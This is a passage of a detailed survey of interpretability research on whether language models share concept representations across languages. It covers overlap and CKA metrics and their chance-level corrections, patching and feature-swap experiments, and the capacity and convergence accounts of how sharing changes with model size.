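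A few such features are enough to raise the chance IoU substantially. Suppose each text activates 1,000 of 100,000 features. If those features are random, the chance IoU is 0.005. If 500 of them are active on every text and the other 500 vary, the chance IoU rises to 0.34. If a larger model has the same 500 generic features but activates 1,500 varying ones, its chance IoU is 0.15, less than half as high. Something similar might explain why the baseline fell with size in Karne's Serbian experiment.

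Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) show in *LangFIR* how common generic features are. They looked for features that identify a particular language, to steer a model into writing in it. They started with features active in all of 100 sentences in that language. Then they gave the model sequences of tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, which have no meaning and belong to no language, and removed every feature that was also active in all of those sequences.

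In Llama-3.1-8B, this removed nearly all the candidates and usually left fewer than five features per language. One removed feature, number 2618 at layer 18, has an activation density of 88% and responds to almost anything. Another, number 3157, responds to surface patterns such as formatted headings and punctuation. An overlap score would count both as shared between any two languages, though neither represents a concept like smallness.

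This result covers only features that were active in all 100 varied sentences, which would exclude a feature for smallness. It therefore doesn't show that nearly all shared features are generic. It matters most for measures that require a feature or neuron to respond to every text, as Chen and colleagues' neuron test does.

A baseline of unrelated texts removes most of the overlap from a feature like 2618, which is active whether or not the texts match. It works less well for a feature like 3157. A heading or list usually keeps its format in translation, so features for that format are active in both versions, but an unrelated paragraph may have no heading or list. The shared format then raises the score above the baseline, regardless of meaning. Comparing each text with an unrelated one in the same format would avoid this.

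### Why longer texts overlap more

In September 2025, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee of Anthropic reported that the IoU between translations increases with the length of the text. The chance formula predicts an increase, but they considered two possible reasons:

- Irrelevant activations could dominate the score. Some features are weakly active because the model is unsure or the dictionary is imperfect, and others track things like position in the text.
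- The model could build up a fuller representation of the content as it reads, and more of that representation could be common to both languages.

To find out which explanation was right, they compared individual sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentence of a paragraph is on average no longer than the first, so irrelevant activations should give both about the same overlap. If the model builds up a fuller representation, the last sentences should overlap more, and they usually did.

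They then repeated the comparison with unrelated paragraphs. By the last sentence, the model should have a more specific representation of each paragraph's subject, so unrelated last sentences should overlap less than unrelated first ones. This prediction also held. Jermyn and Gurnee concluded that the model has a richer understanding later in the text, though they present the work as preliminary.

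The experiment makes it unlikely that irrelevant activations explain the whole trend. If late sentences activated more generic features, unrelated last sentences should have overlapped more too. But whole-paragraph scores combine the features from every token, so chance overlap can add to the trend by an amount the experiment doesn't measure.

The result for unrelated paragraphs could also occur because opening sentences resemble each other more than closing ones do. Any features that mark the start of a text would be active in every opening sentence.

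The experiment compared only English and French, and it didn't compare model sizes. Text length would matter for a size comparison even if the fuller representation explained the whole trend. A larger model may make better use of context, so its lead over a smaller model could be greater on longer paragraphs.

### Wider latents and more layers

Some researchers compare latents directly, without a dictionary. A common score for this is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of latents are arranged, ignoring rotation. Let each row of *X* be the latent for an English sentence, and the same row of *Y* the latent for its French translation, after subtracting each language's average. Then

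CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are identical up to rotation and scale.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this score rises with the width of the latents even when *X* and *Y* are unrelated. With *n* pairs of latents and *d* numbers in each, XᵀY has d² entries, one for each pairing of a dimension in *X* with one in *Y*. Correlations in a finite sample of random data are almost never exactly zero, so each entry adds a small positive amount when squared, and the number of entries grows faster than the denominator. The chance level is of order d/n, or about d/(n + d) for random latents that vary equally in all directions.

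The same inflation affects latents that do share something. If the score would be *c* with unlimited data, the measured score is about

(c + d/n) ÷ (1 + d/n)

Suppose *c* is 0.25 and a researcher has 4,096 pairs of sentences. The two widths below are those of the smallest and largest Llama-2:

| | d = 4,096 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Measured score | 0.63 | 0.75 |
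| Measured score minus chance level | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Corrected score | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sharing doesn't change with width in this example, but the raw score rises and the score after simple subtraction falls. Only the corrected score, calculated as it was for IoU, shows no change. Real latents vary much more in some directions than in others, so the inflation is usually smaller than it is here. But Gröger and colleagues also found inflation in real image models, where the correction they needed grew with width when the number of images stayed at 1,024.

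Depth can also inflate the measured growth. Researchers often compare many layers and report the best match, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If each layer's score were independent noise, the best of 32 layers would be about 2.1 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 80 about 2.4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

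Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling the pairs. In a comparison of languages, this would mean matching each English sentence with the translation of a different one:

1. Calculate the score for the correct pairs.
2. Shuffle the pairs at random and calculate the score again, at least 200 times.
3. Take a score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, and use it as the baseline in the corrected score.
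4. If the reported score is the best over many layers, apply the same shuffle to every layer and find the best score again each time.

The last step is necessary because correcting each layer separately and then choosing the best one still favours deeper models. Shuffling removes only the match between each text and its partner, and keeps the model's width, its number of layers and the generic properties of the texts the same. A baseline of unrelated paragraphs does the same for IoU.

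The researchers used this method to re-examine an earlier claim that networks develop more similar representations as they scale. They compared 204 pairs of language and image models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and the researchers found no systematic increase with scale. For an existing version of CKA that corrects for sample size, the correlation fell from 0.65 to about zero. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance after the correction.

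The trend held for a different kind of score, mutual nearest neighbours, whose correlation with capability was 0.85 before the correction and 0.84 after it. This score measures how many of an item's closest neighbours in one model are also among its closest neighbours in the other. Its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the number of items, so it doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 images, the chance level is about 1%.

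Gröger and colleagues compared different models that process text, images or video, not languages within one model. We can reasonably infer that their result also applies to languages, because the algebra depends only on the width of the latents and the number of pairs. A study that found that CKA between English and French rises in wider models would need the same correction.

None of the open-model size comparisons described earlier uses CKA. The closest method to it is Peng and Søgaard's rotation test on Llama-2. A rotation is easier to fit in wider latents, especially when the fit includes the test words. The 70B model should therefore have scored higher than the 13B one, but it didn't, so width probably didn't determine the result.

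### Tokenizers and translations

The same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another, which affects IoU. In the earlier example with a density of 0.1%, an English text of 100 tokens activates about 9.5% of the features and an Arabic translation of 200 tokens activates about 18%. Even if every feature from the English text were also active in the Arabic one, the IoU would be only about 0.53.

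A newer model whose tokenizer handles Arabic better would have a higher limit, and its score could rise without any change in how it represents concepts. This mainly affects comparisons between generations, since models of different sizes in the same series usually share a tokenizer.

*One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) addresses similar problems in measuring how many tokens two languages share. Punctuation and spaces inflate the raw overlap, so the researchers leave out punctuation. They weight tokens by frequency so that rare tokens don't count as much as common ones, and they sample the same number of tokens from each language because unequal amounts of text distort the result. Studies of features could take the same precautions.

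Machine translation may also raise the overlap. A sentence-by-sentence translation is probably closer in structure to the original than a text written independently in the other language. Both models in the Claude comparison processed the same machine translations, so this similarity can't by itself produce a difference between them. But Haiku might represent Claude's style of French or Chinese better than the smaller model does. Repeating the comparison with human translations would test this.

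### Which size comparisons have which controls?

Karne's two studies of Gemma 3 come closest to a clean test of overlap, because they use unrelated sentences as a baseline and dictionaries with the same number of features at every model size.

| Comparison | Controls | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, two Claude models | same paragraphs for both models; unrelated paragraphs as a baseline in the plots | different dictionaries; no stated baseline for the published ratio; machine translations |
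| Karne, Serbian in two scripts | unrelated sentences as a baseline; same dictionary size; only the last token counted | 30 sentences; smaller models know less Serbian |
| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, English and Russian | unrelated sentences as a baseline; same dictionary size | sizes compared mainly to check the overall pattern |
| *Qwen-Scope* | features chosen by contrast with harmless text, which excludes most generic ones | twice as many features for the larger model |
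| Bogdanov and Huang | same limit of 128 active features | dictionary sizes vary across the study |
| Harrasse and colleagues | sequences of 16 tokens, balanced across five languages; tokenizers trained on equal amounts of each language for their own models | generic features count as multilingual; dictionaries differ in relative size |
| Chen and colleagues | removal of random neurons for comparison | neurons must matter for every sentence, which favours generic ones |
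| *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* | prompts that differ only in the subject; heads measured by their effect on the answer | covers only verb forms |
| Peng and Søgaard | test words left out of the fit in the main version; a stricter test without rotation | latents differ in width |

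## Do shared features do the same work in every language?

Some shared features do the same work in every language, but many don't. Researchers have changed the concept a model translates without changing the output language, even when they used a representation of the concept averaged over several languages. But in tests of individual features that are active in several languages, many have little effect on the output or work differently in each language.

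A feature can be active in two languages but matter in only one. For example, the subjects of "he speaks" and its Swedish translation, "han talar", are both third person singular, so the same feature could respond to both. In English, the feature would affect the verb, because "he" takes "speaks" while "I" takes "speak". Swedish uses "talar" with every subject, so the feature would not affect the verb there, but it would still count as shared under intersection over union (IoU).

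*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* found a difference like this in attention heads. In languages where the verb changes with the subject, the heads that matter most for the verb direct about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, where the verb doesn't change. English moves closer to the first group in the third person singular, the one case where its verb changes. A head that is important in two languages whose verbs change also divides its attention in nearly the same way in both.

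Activation patching can test whether a feature or latent has the same function in two languages. If it does, copying its activation from a run in one language into a run in the other should affect the output in the same way as the activation it replaces.

### Changing the concept without the language

Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, tested this on whole latents in Llama-2-7B, and extended the work in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They paired prompts such as one that translates the German word for "book" into Italian and one that translates the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the latent at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

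- Up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave "limone", the Italian for "lemon".
- In later layers, it gave "libro", the Italian for "book".

The last token therefore holds the output language several layers before it holds the concept, and in between the researchers could change the language alone. (This order may depend on the task. *Separating Tongue from Thought* mentions a study of factual recall that found the opposite order.)

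To change the concept alone, researchers replaced the latents at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. When the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave the Chinese word for "book".

Two explanations fit these results. The model could represent concepts separately from language and need one process per output language to turn them into words, so ten languages would require 10 processes. Or it could store a separate version of each concept for each language and need a process for every ordered pair of languages, so ten languages would require 90.

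To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the latents for the same concept over five prompts with different input and output languages. If a latent is the sum of a concept and a language, as Schut and colleagues proposed, the average is

average latent = z_book + (z_German + z_Dutch + z_Chinese + z_Spanish + z_Russian) ÷ 5

If five languages share one representation of "book", averaging across them preserves the whole concept. If each language has its own version, the average is a mixture of five different representations, which should be hard to translate.

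Putting the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages didn't help, so the gain came from combining languages. The researchers compare this to a majority vote, in which languages where the model represents the word well make up for those where it doesn't.

One weakness is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word itself. A second experiment avoids this problem by having the model write an English definition from an average of latents for words in other languages. The definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the English word.

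The argument against separate stores is also inconclusive. Separate processes could each respond weakly to their own fifth of the average and together still favour the right word. But these processes would have to work on mixtures unlike anything in normal text, so a shared concept is the simpler explanation. This explanation may not hold for every concept, since the experiments used common words for things that are easy to picture and no words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

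Averaging also helped in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B only on definitions. Both Llama-2 sizes can therefore use an averaged concept, but the researchers didn't compare how much each relies on shared concepts.

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of patching to follow how shared concepts emerge in the model EuroLLM during training. This could show when sharing begins, but not whether it depends on the number of parameters.

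### Swapping feature values between languages

Bogdanov and Huang tested individual features by swapping their values between six languages, in five models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They took two solutions to the same maths problem, such as one in English and one in French, and replaced the shared features' values in the French latent with their English values. They left unchanged whatever the sparse autoencoder (SAE) had failed to capture. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities just before its answer, with and without the swap.

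They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. To correct for the number of features swapped, they calculated

disruption per shared feature = (KL between languages − KL within one language) ÷ number of shared features

A low score means that the features are close to interchangeable. These are the results for four of the models, with disruption averaged over the layers tested:

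| Model | Share of active features in common | Disruption per shared feature | Swaps that changed the most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.025 | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.011 | 13–38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.012 | 9–18% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.014 | 18–63% |

(The fifth model, Phi-3-mini, shared 1% to 17%.)

The proportion of features shared across languages is about 16 times as large in Gemma as in Llama, but swapping a shared feature is about equally disruptive in both models. The overlap count therefore gives almost no indication of how interchangeable the features are.

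Many of the shared features may have little to do with mathematical concepts. The most consistently shared ones respond to things like the punctuation at the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces an answer. This could explain why sharing in Qwen keeps rising towards the last layers, whereas other studies find that it peaks in the middle.

The features carry some information about the problem. In 25 of 28 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language disrupted the model less than values from a different problem or values shuffled between features. In one of the three exceptions, values from a different problem disrupted Gemma no more than values from the same problem did. Gemma's shared features may therefore be largely generic, at least in the layer the researchers tested.

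All these results apply only to problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages. That was 202 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B, but only 60 for Llama, so the Llama results are less certain.

### Why similar geometry isn't enough

Bogdanov and Huang trained a second SAE for each layer, adding an objective that rewards similar feature activations for the same problem in different languages. This raised centered kernel alignment (CKA) between languages at nearly every layer of every model. If CKA reliably indicated function, the new features should also have been easier to swap.

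They were easier to swap at all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of the 16 in Gemma. Llama had the largest gains in CKA, up to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A feature can score as fully shared between two languages even when swapping its values between them would change the model's output. Suppose a feature has values of 1, 2 and 3 on three problems in English, and 10, 20 and 30 on the same problems in French. The IoU is 1 because the feature is active on all three problems in both languages. CKA is also 1, because it ignores overall scale and the French values are the English values multiplied by 10. But if researchers replace the English value for the second problem with the French one, later layers receive 20 instead of 2, which could easily change the output.

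Even with equal values, a feature can have different effects if later layers combine it with language-specific features, which CKA can't detect.

The study compares sizes within a family only for Qwen3, using a 1.7B and a 4B model. Overlap rises with depth similarly in both, and the highest overlap is in the 1.7B model. The causal results differ more. In the earlier half of the layers tested, disruption per shared feature averages about 0.013 in the 4B model and 0.039 in the 1.7B. Shared features may therefore be more interchangeable in the larger model, but the swaps changed the most likely token almost equally often in those layers, in 22% and 25% of cases, and the gap in disruption nearly closes in the last few layers. Because there are only two sizes and each has a separate SAE, these results aren't evidence of a trend, though they are a reason to test more models.

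### Twenty-two recurring features, one clear switch

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested features linked to translation. They looked for features that were active in four settings: English to Chinese with instructions in English, Chinese to English with instructions in Chinese, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language. They found 22 such features in Gemma 2 2B and, by coincidence, also 22 in Gemma 3 4B.

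The researchers then doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, at the last token of the prompt. A feature that helps the model translate should improve translations when doubled and worsen them when set to zero. The researchers scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

One feature in each model stood out for its consistent effect. Doubling feature 5717 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four original settings, and removing it lowered the score in all four. The researchers then tested it in 23 settings, which also included Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese, and found the same pattern in all of them. Feature 2456 at layer 20 of Gemma 3 showed the same pattern in 22 of the 23.

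Feature 5717 seems to make the model start translating. In the English-to-Chinese setting, 36% of Gemma 2's outputs weren't translations into Chinese. Instead, the model often summarised the text or gave advice about it. Doubling the feature reduced the share of these outputs to 22%, and removing the feature increased the share to 53%. The same change had little effect on summarising texts or finding names in them. So this feature is a language-independent representation of a task, rather than of a concept such as smallness.

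The other 21 features in Gemma 2 had small or inconsistent effects. In Gemma 3 the contrast is less sharp than the main result suggests, because six more features changed the score in the expected directions in all four original settings, though mostly by smaller amounts. Removing another feature, number 273 at layer 12, lowered the score by 10 to 20 points in every setting. Doubling it also lowered the score, so the feature doesn't simply turn translation on or off.

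Nguyen and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, so some of the weak features might matter as a group. Still, being active in every setting didn't predict what a feature would do, even in the settings where the researchers had found it.

### What feature counts can miss

Counting features can also miss information that does affect the output. Qian and Scherrer found this while tracing when language and content appear in the latent at the last token. Their patching experiments gave the same order in three models from different families:

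| Model | Layers | Default to English | Content | Final output language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last three columns give the layers at which patching begins to have each effect. In Llama, the changes are more gradual than a single layer number can show.

The content stage also appears in reading comprehension. The researchers chose questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the latent from the correct run into the wrong one. This gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Latents from other questions gave about 26% at layer 17, close to chance for four options. A latent from one language can therefore supply the answer in another, although it might carry only the letter of the chosen option. The translation results suggest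 it carries more, since the choice of source sentence also mattered from layer 17 there.

Qian and Scherrer then checked whether SAE features could explain the default to English. Copying the whole latent, or adding a single average direction, switched 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs to English. With every set of features they tried, only 0% to 5% of outputs were in English, the same as without any change. At the layers where the switch happens, the 50 most relevant features captured only about half of the direction that causes it.

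For closely related languages, however, changing fifty features didn't switch the output language, even though those features captured more than 90% of the difference between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, or between Ukrainian and Russian. Even copying the whole latent rarely switched it. The researchers changed only one token at one layer, so the choice between such similar languages may depend on other tokens or on several layers at once.

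A low overlap count in Llama could also partly reflect what its SAE leaves out. The SAE's reconstruction error was 45% to 74% of the latents' length for Llama, compared with 27% to 55% for Qwen and 4% to 10% for Gemma.

An overlap count is useful for finding candidates for language-independent representations, but it can't replace testing them, because it includes features that hardly affect the output and misses some directions that control it.

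### Have causal tests covered a wide range of sizes?

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, included size as a factor in a causal test of grammar. In one language, they trained a direction *a* that controls, for example, whether the model expects a singular or plural verb. They then used it to change latents in other languages:

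h_new = h + (a·h′ − a·h) a

Here *h* comes from a sentence in the new language with a singular subject, and *h*′ comes from the same sentence with a plural subject. If *h* is (3, 1), *h*′ is (−2, 5) and *a* is (1, 0), the result is (−2, 1), so only the part along *a* changes. If this change makes the model switch from a singular to a plural verb, the direction has the same function in both languages.

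Directions transferred between languages for all three constructions tested: verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions such as "what she saw". The effects were larger than on control tasks with unrelated words or a different construction, and they were larger between languages with similar syntax.

The researchers expected smaller models to share more across languages, because fewer parameters should force them to reuse what they have. They found no significant effect of size in either direction. But they tested only four models, of about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters from three families, so they could have missed a small or moderate effect.

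These are the causal tests that include at least two sizes from one family:

| Study | Sizes in one family | What the researchers changed | Result for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Separating Tongue from Thought* | Llama-2, 7B and 70B | whole latents averaged over languages | works in both, amount of sharing not compared |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | values of shared features | less disruption per feature in the 4B, mainly in earlier layers |
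| Boguraev and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1B and 3B | one direction for each grammatical contrast | no significant effect across all four models |
| *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* | BLOOM, 0.56B to 7.1B; Qwen2, 0.5B to 7B; Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | attention heads | up in some families, about level in others |

The experiments that steered latents towards English used models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they didn't test whether a shared feature has the same effect in each language. Anthropic tested this for a few features by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but didn't repeat the interventions in its smaller model.

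The attention-head study therefore covers the widest range of model sizes. The largest BLOOM and Qwen2 models it tests have about 13 or 14 times as many parameters as the smallest in each family. But it includes no model above 9 billion parameters and covers only verb endings. No study has yet measured how interchangeable concept features are between languages across a full series of model sizes.

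## Why would a larger model share more between languages, or less?

Two plausible accounts make opposite predictions about how size affects sharing. According to the capacity account, a small model shares concepts between languages because it has no room for a separate version of each concept in every language, so a larger model should share less. According to the convergence account, a larger model should share more, because text in every language describes the same world and larger or longer-trained models get better at finding the common structure.

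Both accounts have some support, but most of the evidence comes from very small models, or from varying the training text rather than the model's size.

### Sharing to save space

Suppose a model needs 100 units of capacity for a set of concepts and 10 more for the words of each language. With ten languages, representing the concepts separately for each one takes 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 units, while sharing them takes 100 + 10 × 10 = 200. A model with 300 units can only learn all ten languages by sharing. A model with 2,000 units could do either, so extra capacity allows separate representations, but there is no obvious reason it would make them more likely than shared ones.

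Dufter and Schütze (2020) proposed the capacity account in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* and tested it on BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. They used the New Testament in simple English and a copy in "Fake-English", which they made by adding 2,048 to each token's ID number. The two languages therefore have the same grammar and meaning but no words in common.

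They trained a small BERT, with latents of 64 numbers, and one 12 times as wide, with latents of 768. The wide model has roughly 100 times as many parameters. Their multilinguality score is an average of four accuracies:

μ = (τ_0 + τ_8 + ρ_0 + ρ_8) ÷ 4

Here τ is how often a word's nearest neighbour in the other language is its counterpart, ρ is the same for sentences, and the numbers refer to the input layer and layer 8.

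| | Small model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Words, input layer | .88 | .63 |
| Words, layer 8 | .79 | .47 |
| Sentences, input layer | .16 | .27 |
| Sentences, layer 8 | .97 | .97 |
| Multilinguality score | .70 | .58 |
| Score with language-specific position inputs | .30 | .01 |

The fall from .70 to .58 comes entirely from matching words. The wide model matches sentences at least as well as the small one.

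The last row shows a larger effect. BERT receives a vector for each token's position in the sentence, and both languages normally share these vectors. When each language had its own, the small model still aligned the languages to some extent, but the wide one hardly did at all. Extra capacity seems to matter most when little connects the languages.

Small size alone doesn't make a model share between languages, though. Reversing the word order of every Fake-English sentence lowered the small model's score to .01, although the model still learned its training text about as well. When one half of the text was used for English and the other half for Fake-English, so that no sentence appeared in both, the score was .25.

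The models also differed in learning rate as well as width, with the small model's rate 20 times higher. The wide model became multilingual late in training, mostly after it had begun to overfit, meaning it was getting worse at predicting new text. Different settings might have widened or narrowed the gap.

### From one small book to trillions of tokens

The training text has 228,000 words in each language, so the wide BERT has nearly 200 parameters for every word. Llama-2-70B, by contrast, has about 29 training tokens for every parameter. Even a very large model therefore has much less capacity relative to its training text than the wide BERT had.

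Dufter and Schütze doubt that a model could easily have too many parameters for the 104 Wikipedias used to train the original multilingual BERT. They repeated some experiments on real English, German and Hindi text, but only with the wide architecture, because the small one performed poorly. They therefore didn't retest the effect of size with real languages.

There is more evidence that real multilingual models run short of capacity. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) compared four multilingual models with 20 that handle only English or Spanish. It tested how well a model's latents for an ambiguous word predict people's judgments of its meaning, as with "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Larger models did better, and multilingual models did worse than monolingual ones after allowing for size.

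The multilingual models split words into more tokens, and their latents were less spread out. Together with a measure of attention, these differences statistically accounted for the whole performance penalty. Some of the capacity shortage may therefore be in the vocabulary, and a larger model with the same tokenizer wouldn't fix that part. The results are correlations from older models, and they measure performance rather than sharing. They show that capacity may be scarce, but they don't show that scarcity makes a model share more between languages.

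A shortage of training text can also be mistaken for a shortage of model capacity. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that performance at standardising informal spellings fell by about 40% when a model of fixed size covered 12 languages. When the total amount of text was also fixed, it fell by about 52%. Adding data didn't remove the decline, but the experiment can't separate the effect of too few parameters from the effects of less training per language or interference between languages.

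In principle, a shared representation needs very little extra room. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, proved this by joining a vector for the concept to a vector for the language:

x_(concept, language) = (z_concept, u_language) ÷ √(1 + r²)

where z has length 1 and u has length *r*. Concepts then have the same arrangement in every language. If the language vectors are similar enough to each other, each word is also closer to its translations than to any word for another concept. The number of suitable language vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the extra dimensions needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Thirty are enough for 7,000 languages, while even the smallest Llama-2 has latents of 4,096 numbers.

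The proof assumes that all languages have the same concepts, and it doesn't show that training would produce this arrangement. Bafna and colleagues also trained 4-layer models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. In four of them, alignment and the quality of each language's representations declined as the number of languages grew. The other four generally kept plenty of text for the languages being tested. A model may therefore fail to align languages because it was trained on too little text in them, even if it has enough capacity.

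### Finding the same structure in every language

The convergence account applies to languages the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, summarise the hypothesis as the claim that representations converge towards a shared model of reality as models scale. Gröger and colleagues re-examined this claim, and their correction for width and depth removed much of the apparent growth on one common similarity score.

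Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on models that were each trained on one of nine languages. They gave the models translations of the same sentences and compared the latents with centered kernel alignment (CKA). In the last layer, the average score was 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 after shuffling. Stray English is unlikely to explain the similarity, since it made up at most 0.1% of the lines they sampled from the other languages' training text.

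The latents are also similar enough for one model to use another's. The researchers took an English model's latent for a country, rotated it to fit a German model, and inserted it into a German sentence about another country's capital. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases. Latents from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random latents in about 50%.

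Alignment rose at every step as the training text grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. Between 10 and 100 megabytes, the model also grew from 39 million to 125 million parameters. But the other two steps changed only the amount of text, so more data can increase alignment without a larger model.

The effect of size is much less clear. Five models of about 1 billion parameters, from different research groups, averaged 0.71 on the same sentences, slightly lower than the 125-million-parameter models. The models cover different languages and differ in design and training, so this isn't evidence that size reduces alignment, but it doesn't suggest that size increases it either.

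A multilingual model could arrange concepts the same way in two languages but keep the two arrangements separate, so convergence alone isn't enough for sharing. Something would still have to merge the arrangements, and a shortage of space is one possible cause. Convergence and a shortage of space may therefore explain different parts of the same process.

### Sharing grows during training

Multilingual models seem to merge concepts as they train. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied BLOOM-1B with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns one set of features for several stages of training. For each language, they picked the ten features with the largest estimated effect on subject–verb agreement and counted how many were shared with other languages.

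Between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, the overlap in features between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly. By 341 billion tokens it was clearly higher, although the model was about as accurate as at 55 billion. Early in training, for example, the model had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English. The overlap with Hindi consisted mostly of features for punctuation and brackets, so the sharing of grammar grew mostly among languages with the Latin alphabet.

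*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* reports similar growth for 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", in BLOOM-560M. For each concept and language, the researchers found the 500 neurons whose activity best predicted that the concept was present. By the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons.

The "earthquake" neurons found with Spanish text were activated while the model wrote freely. At 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. At 400,000 steps, it still wrote about earthquakes but mostly in English, so the neurons had become less tied to Spanish.

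The researchers interpret the growth in sharing during training as compression, in which limited capacity pushes the model to replace separate versions of a concept with a common one. But a model that was gradually discovering common structure would probably show the same growth, so this doesn't favour either account. They found the same trend in BLOOM's 7.1B version, but in the main text they don't compare how much the two sizes share between languages.

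### What else changes with size?

In many comparisons, the larger model has also seen more text or a different mix of languages. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, show how much the mix alone can matter. Like the Fake-English experiment, theirs used two copies of English with separate tokens. They measured how far each copy helped the model learn the other:

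token efficiency = tokens a one-language model would need ÷ tokens the bilingual model saw in that language

for the same quality of predictions. A value above 1 means that the other language helped.

In an 85-million-parameter model trained on equal amounts of both copies, the efficiency was 0.89, so training on each copy slightly worsened predictions on the other. With a 90/10 split, the efficiency of the rarer copy was 2.08, meaning that the model trained on 120 million tokens of it but predicted it as well as a one-language model trained on about 250 million. The vectors for matching tokens were also more alike, with an average cosine of 0.28 compared with 0.02.

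A dominant language could therefore encourage sharing without any change in model size. The benefit was weaker with English and French, and the researchers found no sign that imbalance made those languages' latents more alike.

Longer training doesn't always help either. In a 90/10 mix of English and French, the efficiency of the rarer language fell below 1 as training continued. Efficiency measures how much one language helps another, and that help may shrink once the model has seen enough text in both, so this result need not conflict with the growing overlap in BLOOM.

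How much a model shares between languages also depends on which languages it learns. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) controlled how much of each language small models were trained on, and in what order, then tested whether a sentence structure in one language raises the probability a model gives to the same structure in another. The effect was less reliable for less similar languages. In the study of monolingual models, differences in syntax best predicted weak alignment.

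Parameter count combines width and depth. Dufter and Schütze changed only the width and cite an earlier study that found depth to be essential. Harrasse and colleagues found shared middle layers in deeper models but not in the 4-layer model they trained. If width makes separate representations possible and depth makes shared ones easier, sharing could follow almost any trend as models grow wider and deeper.

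### Several sizes, the same text

The accounts agree about much of what should happen:

| Change | Capacity account | Convergence account |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same text | less sharing | more sharing |
| Longer training, same size | more sharing | more sharing |
| More languages, same size | more sharing | no clear prediction |

To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on identical text. Schäfer and colleagues did this with models of 11, 85 and 303 million parameters. For the two copies of English, a 90/10 split helped the rarer copy more in the smallest and largest models than in the middle one. They suggest that the small model shares because its capacity is limited, while the large one may generalise better. For English and French, the rarer language's efficiency nearly doubled at the larger scale. The English and French result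 favours the convergence account, but only over this small range of sizes and only if efficiency is a good guide to sharing.

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) covered a much wider range, from 1.2 million to about 1 billion parameters. Every model was trained on the same 131 billion tokens of English, divided equally between copies of the language with separate vocabularies. With two copies, loss was about 0.15 nats higher than with one (a perplexity about 16% higher). The difference was nearly the same at 14.7 million parameters and at 1 billion.

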